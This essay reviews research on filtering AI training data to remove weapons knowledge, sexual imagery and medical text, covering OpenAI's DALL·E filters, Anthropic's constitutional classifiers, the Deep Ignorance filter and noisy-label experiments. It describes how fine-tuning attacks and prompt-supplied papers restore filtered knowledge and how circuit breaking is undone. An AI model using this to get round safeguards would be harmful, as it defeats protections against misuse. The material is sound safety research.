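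OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had found bias, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. When OpenAI counted the captions again, with each caption weighted like its image, the reductions of 14% and 6% had become 1% and −1%. OpenAI's sentence mixes up the order of the two words, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* gives the result as 1% for "woman" and −1% for "man", which is almost certainly right and means that "woman" was 1% less frequent than before filtering and "man" 1% more frequent. Reweighting reduced the change in frequency for most, but not all, of the keywords OpenAI checked.

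### What reweighting can't repair

Reweighting can only give extra weight to images that remain after filtering. Choi and colleagues assume that every kind of image in one dataset also occurs in the other. If a filter removes every photograph of breastfeeding, reweighting can't make up for the loss.

The keyword count might not reveal this problem. Suppose the filter removes 14 of 100 pictures of women, including every picture of a swimmer. Giving each of the remaining 86 a weight of 1.16 returns the weighted count of "woman" to about 100, but the training data still has no pictures of women swimming. Reweighting doesn't fully repair partial losses either. Counting 250 pictures of dogs twice doesn't bring back the variety of the 750 that the filter removed, and Choi and colleagues warn of this loss of variety in their own method.

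Reweighting can also increase the influence of images the filter missed. A sexual image that gets past the filter probably resembles the images it removed, so the second classifier is likely to give it a high weight. This is a minor problem if recall is close to 100%, but a serious one if the filter misses many sexual images.

Even a perfect repair would only have restored the biases of the original data, including the unfiltered model's tendency to depict CEOs as men. OpenAI dealt with those separately. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, also from 2022, announced a technique that made the people in images more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender.

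### DALL·E 3: a looser filter

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It did so to keep more training data and to reduce the bias against generating women. This avoids some of the limits of reweighting, because harmless images that stay in the dataset don't need a substitute.

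Because the filter was looser, later safeguards had to catch more. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content, and it sometimes drew suggestive images, especially of women, when nobody had asked for them. One prompt that led to this described a person enjoying a picnic. The training data may not be the only reason. To reduce the problem, OpenAI relied partly on a classifier that checked finished images. When it detected a problem, the system generated the image again while steering away from whatever had triggered the classifier. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke such images, the rate at which they appeared fell to 0.7% in the version that OpenAI released. A false alarm at this stage removes or slightly changes one user's image but doesn't affect the training data.

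It isn't clear how much the looser filter helped women's representation. The system card describes the people in DALL·E 3's images as disproportionately white, young and female. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that 86% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were men when prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person" didn't specify gender. Different prompts may explain the contradiction. Neither result isolates the filter's effect, because ChatGPT also rewrote users' prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, and OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely.

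## Anthropic's weapons-knowledge filter: a labeler that tested best and filtered worst

Anthropic had language models write much of the text for training and testing its weapons-content labelers, because labeled documents about weapons are harder to find than the human-labeled pictures OpenAI used to train its image classifiers. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported using these labelers to filter training data for new models. A filter that included the labeler with the best test score did worse than one without it.

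### Constitutional classifiers

The two labelers with the highest scores were constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed the method to screen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It has three steps:

1. People write a constitution, a list of forbidden and permitted content in plain English. The published example concerns chemical weapons. It forbids, among other things, help with producing any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty. It permits the chemistry of baking, laboratory safety and "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". It also permits advice on making a fake ID, because this classifier's only job is to detect chemical weapons content.
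2. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. Since Claude would normally refuse to write the forbidden ones, developers use a "helpful-only" version that they haven't trained to refuse. Paraphrases and translations add variety.
3. Developers train a smaller language model on these examples, along with ordinary harmless text, to score new text.

Developers can also skip the last two steps and give a large model the constitution with each text it should judge. This is a prompted constitutional classifier, while the three-step version is a fine-tuned one.

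Each step can pass on errors. The example's rules on production cover only Schedule 1, which doesn't include chlorine, although armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. A model that followed those rules exactly would label text about chlorine as harmless. Testing may not reveal such a gap when developers use the same constitution to generate, audit and evaluate a classifier's data, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes.

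In the second step, the label depends on what developers asked the model to write, which isn't always what it wrote. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and labeling a refusal "harmful" trains the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. Sharma and colleagues used another model to find and remove refusals. They also left out one batch of machine-written "harmless" examples because it was too similar to the forbidden categories.

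Poor coverage of permitted content can cause misses as well as false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples based on the list of permitted content, their classifiers caught far fewer harmful requests. A classifier trained on little harmless chemistry probably gives it high scores for harm. Developers then have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and more harmful text falls below it.

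In the third step, the smaller model adds errors of its own. Classifiers built from a finished assistant did worse than those built from a model without assistant training, probably because the assistant had already learned a different definition of harm. The classifiers also made more mistakes on advanced science, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

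A finished classifier can then supply labels for another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the scores of a larger constitutional classifier to train one that needs very little compute. The smaller classifier did about as well as one trained on the original labels, but this method can pass on the larger classifier's mistakes.

### Five kinds of labeler and an artificial test

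Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built five kinds of labeler, some in more than one version:

| Labeler | How it judges a document | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the document with a constitution | High |
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model, trained on labeled examples, scores it | Moderate |
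| Holdout loss | Flags text that a model specialized in weapons content predicts much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| FastText | A simple classifier combines learned values for words and word pairs | Low |
| Named entities | Software measures how densely names from a list of sensitive terms occur | Lowest |

Chen and colleagues made harmless test documents by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. They made the harmful ones by asking a helpful-only version of the same model to answer questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons work.

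They scored the labelers by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect labeler scores 1. A good score requires both high precision and high recall, so a labeler with 100% recall but 10% precision gets 0.18. The prompted constitutional classifier came first with 0.96, and the small fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. Chen and colleagues didn't score the list of names this way because they designed it to catch only some of the harmful content.

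An F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake a labeler makes more often. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents, a labeler that catches everything harmful but also flags 83 harmless documents scores 0.96. A labeler that misses 77 harmful documents but flags no harmless ones also scores 0.96. Used as filters, the first would keep all the harmful documents out of training, while the second would let 7.7% of them through. Chen and colleagues don't say which kind of mistake the prompted classifier made more often.

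### The reversal

Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was expensive, Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small fine-tuned classifier. They tried it alone, with the list of names flagging additional documents, and with the prompted classifier as a second step, which presumably checked only the documents the fine-tuned classifier had flagged.

They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and measured how much of the accuracy on WMDP above the guessing level of 25% was left:

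score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

A score of 1 means that filtering made no difference, and a score of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. They calculated this score for several thresholds, along with the equivalent score for harmless chemistry and biology questions.

Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced weapons-related performance, and adding the list of names didn't consistently improve the result. But when Chen and colleagues added the prompted classifier, the score rose slightly above 1, meaning that models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. They therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

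### Why the better labeler made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic test documents were too different from real training documents. Claude's answer to a WMDP question is a focused text on one sensitive subject, while on the web the same fact may take up two sentences in a long patent or a history of the Cold War. The prompted classifier also had an advantage on the test because a version of the same model wrote the text it judged. Chen and colleagues add that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn the finer distinctions from examples.

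Earlier results support this explanation. When Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers on conversations, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than smaller fine-tuned models, even with 32 examples in its prompt. The harmless half of Chen and colleagues' test was probably also easy, because they based it on MMLU. If their classifiers resembled those of Sharma and colleagues, graduate-level questions would have produced many more false alarms.

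The two-step design may also have played a part. If the second step checks only the documents that the first step flagged, it can put documents back into the training data but can't remove any more. Suppose the first step flags 94 of 100 target documents. If the second step confirms 96% of those, the filter removes 90 of the 100, but if it confirms only 10%, the filter removes 9. A second step can overrule most of the first step's flags, as it does in the newest system described by Cunningham and colleagues, which screens conversations. The first step in that system is deliberately oversensitive and flags about 5.5% of traffic. The second step corrects for this, and the system ends up blocking only 0.05%.

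But a filter that simply removes too little can be made stricter by lowering the first threshold, and Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds. The two-step filter probably had no benefit because the prompted classifier cleared many of the documents from which models learn WMDP answers, even though it had recognized such content almost perfectly in the synthetic test. The two-step design explains how the prompted classifier could clear documents that the first step had flagged, but not why it judged real documents so differently from synthetic ones.

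It's also possible that the prompted classifier was right to clear them. WMDP is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the knowledge it tests as "not unsafe in itself". A university page on virus genetics might help a model answer some of the questions, yet someone applying the constitution carefully could reasonably call it harmless. If the fine-tuned classifier tended to flag advanced science, it would remove the page and get the better result on WMDP despite being the less accurate labeler. The synthetic test is some evidence against this, because the prompted classifier flagged most answers to WMDP questions. But those were direct answers from a model with no training to refuse, and they may have looked more suspicious than a textbook page with the same facts.

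Chen and colleagues could have tested this by reading a few hundred documents that the fine-tuned classifier flagged and the prompted one cleared, but they don't report doing so. The most likely explanation is still that the prompted classifier judged real documents differently from synthetic ones, but it's unclear how many of those judgments were wrong.

None of this explains why performance rose above the level without filtering. A filter that lets every document through should score 1. One possible cause is that Chen and colleagues kept the datasets the same size by drawing the filtered data from a larger pool, which in effect replaced the removed documents with others. If a filter removed 20,000 harmless documents from a dataset of 1,000,000 that included 5,000 target documents, the replacements would include about 100 target documents, and the filtered dataset would have 2% more of them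 than the unfiltered one. But this would require the filter to flag target documents at a lower rate than documents in general, which is hard to believe of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Chance is a better explanation. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points for each of their main WMDP results. Two such results can easily differ by half a point, which would change the score by about 0.06. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the two-step filter did harm, though the evidence that it failed to help is stronger.

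### A nuclear classifier meets the news

Anthropic had similar trouble with a classifier it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the two tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, had no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

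These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, although harmful prompts are rare in real use. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would have a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that only discussed current events in the Middle East. These conversations were less clear-cut than the synthetic prompts, which had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Anthropic says the classifier still performed well overall, and a later step that summarized several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. This worked because the errors were false alarms; the later step couldn't have found weapons conversations that the classifier had failed to flag.

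### What the chosen filter achieved

At a threshold of 0.939, filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report.

The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered one about 8. Because the unfiltered model knew so little, the experiment provides little evidence about how well the filter would work on a much more capable model.

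The size of the reduction is also uncertain. If the 0.4-point uncertainties are independent standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues also appear to have chosen both the filter and the threshold after seeing results on the same benchmark, which tends to inflate the reported reduction slightly.

Anthropic found no significant drop at this threshold in harmless abilities, including general academic knowledge, MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and the prediction of prose and code. Results for math were noisier across thresholds. The comparison was fair because the filtered model trained on as much text as the unfiltered one. But MMLU's chemistry and biology questions are mostly at high school and college level. If the classifier's false alarms were concentrated in graduate-level science, as they were for Sharma and colleagues, these tests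 could easily have missed the damage.

The remaining performance on WMDP could come from target documents that the classifier missed, or from harmless science that helps answer the questions. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter reduced a model to chance on biology, but it also removed more than 8% of the training documents. Chen and colleagues don't report how much their filter removed, so it's hard to tell whether it was less accurate or just less strict.

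They did review samples of flagged documents by hand and found that they matched the information they wanted to remove. This suggests that the classifier's precision was good but, as with OpenAI's image filters, doesn't measure its recall. To measure recall, they would have needed to read some unflagged documents as well.

In 2026, Anthropic called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed capabilities, so a version for vetted virologists would need its own training run. Anthropic's proposed alternative is a network with removable compartments. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) leaves open how well this works when labeling errors aren't random. The prompted classifier's errors were not random if it systematically cleared real documents that it would have flagged in synthetic form.

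## The Deep Ignorance filter: a recall figure that could not reveal some misses

Anthropic didn't report the recall of its weapons-knowledge filter on real documents. O'Brien and colleagues did report recall for their filter's word list, about 98% in each of two tests. That figure is probably about right for scientific papers, but it means very little for ordinary web pages, because the only web pages in the tests were ones the word list had already flagged.

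### The models behind the filter

The strict version of the filter drops every document with two or more terms from the word list, while the two-stage version has a small classifier review those documents and return some of them to the training data. Large models shaped almost every part of the filter and of the tests that followed:

| Model | Job | What its mistakes affect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Picked terms for the word list | Which documents the filter flags at all |
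| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles | The classifier's training and the tests of the word list |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Labeled about 75,000 web documents | The classifier's training and one test of the word list |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrote examples for the prompts used to pick terms and rewrite papers | Both of those jobs |
| ModernBERT-Large | Reviewed flagged documents | Which of them return to the training data |
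| Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B | Found WMDP questions that models can answer from the options alone | The trained model's multiple-choice score |
| OpenAI o3 | Found WMDP questions that make no sense without the options | The trained model's fill-in score |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts | The test of whether a model can use text in its prompt |

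To make the word list, Llama 3.3 70B extracted the technical terms from 15,231 target papers. It then assessed each term on its own and kept those relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues also required that at least 40% of a term's occurrences in their collection of biology papers be in target papers. A term could therefore occur more often in harmless papers than in target ones and still make the list, which helps explain why "bioinformatics" was on it.

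Each rewritten paper kept the original's label, so a lecture based on a target paper counted as a target document. The rewriter is Llama 3.1 8B in the methods section but Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large, in the appendix with the prompts. The discrepancy matters because a weaker model is more likely to lose the technical content, which would leave a harmless text with a "target" label.

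For the web documents, O'Brien and colleagues instructed Llama to label borderline cases as target and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. They then trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model built for tasks such as classification, on all 198,184 labeled documents. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so a score slightly above 1% for any part of a document was enough to remove it. They give precision and recall for the word list but not for the classifier.

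With such a low threshold, the two stages together removed some surprising documents. A small random sample of the removed documents included a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a canceled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about making .NET code harder to reverse-engineer. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that their filters probably had a high false-positive rate. They didn't measure accuracy on the actual training data because labeling enough of it would have been too difficult.

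### How recall rose from 98.02% to 98.21%

One test of the word list used WMDP papers and their rewrites, which together included 9,782 target documents. The other test added web documents, 1,027 of which Llama had labeled as target. Recall rose from 98.02% to 98.21%, which makes it look as if the word list worked at least as well on web pages as on papers.

However, Llama had only labeled web documents that the word list had flagged, so the word list was certain to catch all 1,027. The published figures fit this exactly. Only 194 misses would give a recall of 98.02% on 9,782 documents. Adding 1,027 documents with no misses makes 194 misses among 10,809 documents, a recall of 98.21%.

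O'Brien and colleagues don't publish the numbers of misses and false alarms. The ones in this table are inferences from their percentages and the sizes of their test sets:

| | Papers and rewrites | Added web documents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 1,027 | 10,809 |
| Misses (inferred) | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| Recall | 98.02% | 100% (inferred) | 98.21% |
| Harmless documents | 12,884 | 6,637 | 19,521 |
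| False alarms (inferred) | about 6,860 | 6,637 | about 13,500 |
| Precision | 58.28% | 13.4% (inferred) | 44.02% |

The published accuracy figures are about 0.1 percentage points lower than these counts imply, so the test sets may have differed slightly from their published sizes. A difference that small wouldn't affect the argument.

Precision fell from 58% to 44% for the same reason that recall rose. All 6,637 harmless web documents in the test were ones that the word list had wrongly flagged.

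Llama's labels allow a better estimate of precision on web pages. Llama labeled roughly 75,000 flagged documents and marked about 11% of them as target. If those documents were a fair sample, the strict filter dropped about eight harmless web documents for every target one. Flagged targets would then make up a little under 1% of the corpus, close to the 0.94% that the classifier confirmed at a threshold of 0.5. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because the classifier had learned from Llama's labels.

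Labeling only flagged documents made sense for training the classifier, which reviews only those. But these labels can't measure the word list's recall, just as OpenAI couldn't find misses by checking flagged images.

### What the word list could have missed

In the main phase, the word list left about 375 million documents unflagged. The number of target documents among them is unknown. By Llama's labels, the flagged documents included about 3.9 million targets. If one in 1,000 unflagged documents was also a target, the word list missed 375,000 targets and its recall on web text was about 91%. If one in 100 was, its recall was about 51%. Either recall is compatible with the 98.21% in the test, and only reading a sample of unflagged documents could show which is closer to the truth.

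The most likely misses are texts that describe a target topic in everyday words. Llama was instructed to pick terms that would be "rare or nonexistent outside of scientific literature", so the list leaves out most of the words a non-scientist would use. A forum post that referred to a virus by a nickname and described laboratory work in plain English might not contain any listed terms. The filter also passed documents with only one listed term, which probably affected short texts most.

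The rewritten papers do not test for this problem. The rewrites changed the style of a paper, but the instructions for lectures and articles required the model to keep all technical terminology, and a word list can detect only vocabulary. The rewrites also make the test look larger than it was, because 7,338 of the 9,782 target documents are versions of the same 2,444 papers.

The word list may still have missed little. Its terms came from papers other than the 2,444 used to test it. Detailed laboratory instructions are also hard to write without technical vocabulary, and the list was broad enough to flag more than half of the harmless documents in the first test. I think recall was probably high for technical text in English and much lower for plain-language text, which is also less likely to contain the details that matter most.

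### One set of papers for the filter and the exam

O'Brien and colleagues had another reason to think recall was high. Filtering brought some WMDP scores down to about the level of guessing, so the filter must have removed enough of the relevant text. This is better evidence than the recall figure because it depends on what a model learned from the whole corpus, including documents the word list didn't flag. But it only covers subjects that WMDP asks about, and those subjects come from the same papers as the filter.

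O'Brien and colleagues took the terms for the word list from the forget set, which includes the papers behind the WMDP questions. The forget set also supplied most of the classifier's target examples and most of the target documents for testing recall. They also adjusted Llama's labeling instructions until its labels agreed well with a validation set made up largely of WMDP papers and rewrites. They couldn't hold back the papers behind the questions, because WMDP's makers haven't published which paper each question came from.

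Suppose the forget set contained nothing about crop diseases. The word list would have few terms for them, the classifier would have few examples of them, and the benchmark would have no questions about them. The trained model could learn everything on the web about crop diseases and still score 25% on WMDP. Higher recall on WMDP papers wouldn't help, because the definition of the target leaves out crop diseases.

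The shared source probably also makes the filter look better on the subjects that WMDP does cover. Two groups of experts would choose somewhat different papers and write different questions, so a word list based on one group's papers should fit that group's questions best. A benchmark written by people who had never seen the forget set would be a fairer test.

### One stage or two

Some WMDP questions are easy to answer without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, and three language models that were shown only the options all answered the same 405 of 1,273 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions from their multiple-choice test. They also made a fill-in test, in which the model is never shown the options side by side. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice.

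They trained one model without filtering and four with different combinations of the two versions of the filter:

| Main phase | Late phase | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Word list | Two stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
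| Two stages | Two stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Two stages | Word list | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

All four filters worked. The filtered models did little or no better than guessing on the fill-in test, but they still scored 9 to 12 points above guessing on the multiple-choice test. By the measure Anthropic used for its own filter, the strict filter left 58% of the original margin over guessing on multiple choice and none on fill-in.

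The remaining margin may reflect knowledge that got past the filter, or good guessing. One failed experiment suggests guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with false information and added the result to the training data, hoping to make the model's ignorance more durable. On most of their tests, this was more likely to raise WMDP scores than lower them. False statements shouldn't teach a model true ones, so they suspect that exposure to biological vocabulary made the model better at guessing.

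One-stage and two-stage filters led to similar WMDP scores. With 1,076 fill-in questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the four filters could easily be due to chance. Adding the classifier in the late phase cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96% with no clear loss of effectiveness. In Anthropic's experiment, a second step had canceled out the benefit of the first. The classifier here may have avoided that because it was trained on real web documents and its threshold was low enough to confirm anything slightly suspicious.

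The two models with a two-stage filter in the late phase also did better on MMLU than their counterparts, by 0.7 and 1.6 points, as one would expect if the word list's false alarms had deprived their counterparts of some academic knowledge. The rise in the general average from 56.05% to 57.88% is less meaningful because almost all of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when O'Brien and colleagues trained two of the models further on multiple-choice questions, so they can change for reasons that have little to do with filtering.

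When Deep Ignorance used both filter stages in the late phase of training, it replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text roughly constant, but it probably also made any target documents the classifier had missed a little more common in the training data.

### Fine-tuning and text in the prompt

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The longest attack in ten earlier studies ran for 3,000 steps.

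WMDP scores rose for every model, but the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues tested still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model at the end of fine-tuning. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles a finished model's processing of the forget set. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid it, and so did even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, from which the filtered models learned nothing about the target.

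This result is more impressive because the attacker had the same papers that the question writers used. But the filtered models did learn from those papers, though not enough to catch up, so the result doesn't justify co-author Stephen Casper's claim, in a University of Oxford press release, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

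O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They say that 10,000 steps is few in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to put together. But an attacker doesn't need to supply data on anything the labeler missed, because the model has already learned it.

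Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text in its prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts in the forget set. Without the abstracts, a filtered model did little better than guessing, but with the right abstract in the prompt it came close to the unfiltered model. Even a perfect labeler wouldn't prevent this, because the model can still read scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, since a person with a search tool could find the text directly. That seems too optimistic if the person needs help understanding the text.

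Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models much worse at answering from the abstracts. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

### Protein models: better labels, but an 80-dollar repair

A filter can get its labels without a language model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study led in part by the UK AI Security Institute, describes removing viral proteins from the training data of models that read amino-acid sequences instead of text. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could select viral ones by taxonomy. Their broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins with similar sequences.

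Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at predicting others. Even with these labels, though, the damage varied between virus families. The largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, became much worse at predicting how mutations affect proteins from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but its predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. When the models predicted the protein sequences themselves, performance tended to fall most for the virus families that the unfiltered models predicted best.

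Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought average performance on viral proteins back to the unfiltered level for at most about $80 of computing. The cost is similar for the text filter, where Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run like those of O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50. The protein case differs because most of the relevant data is public and already labeled, so anyone can collect viral proteins using the same records that let a developer find and remove them.

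The study is also relevant to subjects missing from WMDP. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from a 650-million-parameter model's training data, the model got worse at those families but stayed about as good at most others. If language models behave similarly, removing the subjects in the forget set would do little to reduce what a model learns about dangerous subjects outside it.

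## Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Web text doesn't come with ready-made labels like those in protein databases, so developers who filter it rarely know how much they missed or how the misses affected the trained model. Researchers can measure that effect by starting with good labels, corrupting a known share of them and training models on the result. Rathi and Radford did this with medical text, and Shilov and colleagues did it with Spanish. Both found that a filter loses much of its effect after fairly few errors. Shilov and colleagues also tested a training method that is less affected by misses than filtering is.

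### Labeling every token

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens, so they needed training examples with a label on each one. They got these from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognizable subject, so the active ones give a rough description of what the model is processing at that token. The labeling had three steps:

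1. They took a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each of its roughly 16,000 features, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided from the descriptions which ones were medical. After dropping features whose descriptions fitted badly, they had 600.
2. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above average). One feature wasn't enough, because some of the general health features also respond to ordinary biochemistry.
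3. They added neighboring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to label all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford labeled a sample this way and trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens. The classifier reads text in both directions because the words after "virus", for example, may show whether it infects people or computers. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894.

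That score measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which also contain errors. Rathi and Radford call the labels "noisy in systematic ways", and they chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at the results.

### Filtering tokens or whole documents

Rathi and Radford trained on educational web pages, about 77% of which contained at least one medical token by their classifier's count. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Dropping whole documents therefore discarded a lot of harmless text and still left medical text in the remaining documents.

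They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered data, on data without the flagged documents, and on data with one of two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking keeps medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

To compare the filters, they estimated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, this compute slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. When developers balance model size and data in the usual way, compute grows with the square of model size. So after document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. After token removal,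 it did about as well as one with 22 million.

The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than the figure of 30. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters and would have used around 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so a 7,000-fold slowdown is probably an extrapolation beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. The test text also favors the token filter. Rathi and Radford used the autoencoder's labels to remove non-medical tokens from their medical test articles, so the test also omits any medical content that the autoencoder mislabels as non-medical.

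Other tests don't have this problem. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained on filtered data scored near chance, whichever filter was used. Token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of these sets and on the medical part of MMLU, but no worse on other subjects. The difference was larger in free-form answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled answer about contaminated food, while a token-filtered one listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering clearly removed more medical knowledge, even if the factor of 7,000 is too high.

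### The first errors cost the most

Rathi and Radford then took their best classifier's labels and flipped a random share of them, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. If the classifier is right with probability *a* and each label flips with probability *r*, a label can end up correct in two ways. Either the classifier was right and the label didn't flip, which has probability *a*(1 − *r*), or the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it, which has probability *r*(1 − *a*). All other labels are wrong:

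error = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

For *a* = 0.89 and *r* = 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, or about 19%.

| Labels flipped | Total error |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| 5% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 18.8% |
| 20% | 26.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

They trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The first increases in labeling error made filtering much less effective, while further increases made less and less difference.

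One would expect this if a model learns most from its first examples of a subject. Letting through one more percentage point of the medical text doubles the amount the model sees if the filter was letting through 1%, but adds only a fortieth if it was letting through 40%.

Developers can't look up their own labeler's error rate on this curve, because the rate combines misses and false alarms. If the classifier flags 200,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, flipping 10% of the labels puts 20,000 flagged tokens back into training and removes 80,000 unflagged ones. The model learns medicine mainly from the 20,000 restored tokens, which account for only a fifth of the flips. A labeler whose errors were all false alarms could have the same 19% error rate and miss nothing.

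The curve also starts at 11%, so it doesn't show what happens when labels are nearly perfect. Shilov and colleagues tested that range with a target that is easy to label. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate a collection of simple children's stories into Spanish, trained small models on both versions, and treated Spanish as the target. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set exactly how many Spanish stories a simulated filter missed. When it missed even a few percent of them, the models' predictions of Spanish improved quickly.

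Rathi and Radford also compared the six token classifiers they had built along the way, each set to flag exactly 20% of tokens, and found that the more accurate ones made better filters. Filtering was around ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning.

### Trading precision for recall

A developer who can't build a better classifier can still lower the threshold of the existing one so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed different shares of the corpus. Stricter filters left models with less medical knowledge and, with enough compute, brought them closer to the ideal of being bad at medicine and good at everything else. The researchers argue that a strict filter removes nearly all of the target text but only part of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects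 from what remains.

Filtering out many more tokens than the medical ones worsens performance in all areas at any given model size. For example, if a fifth of all tokens are medical and the filter removes half of all tokens, it removes three eighths of the harmless ones even if it catches every medical one.

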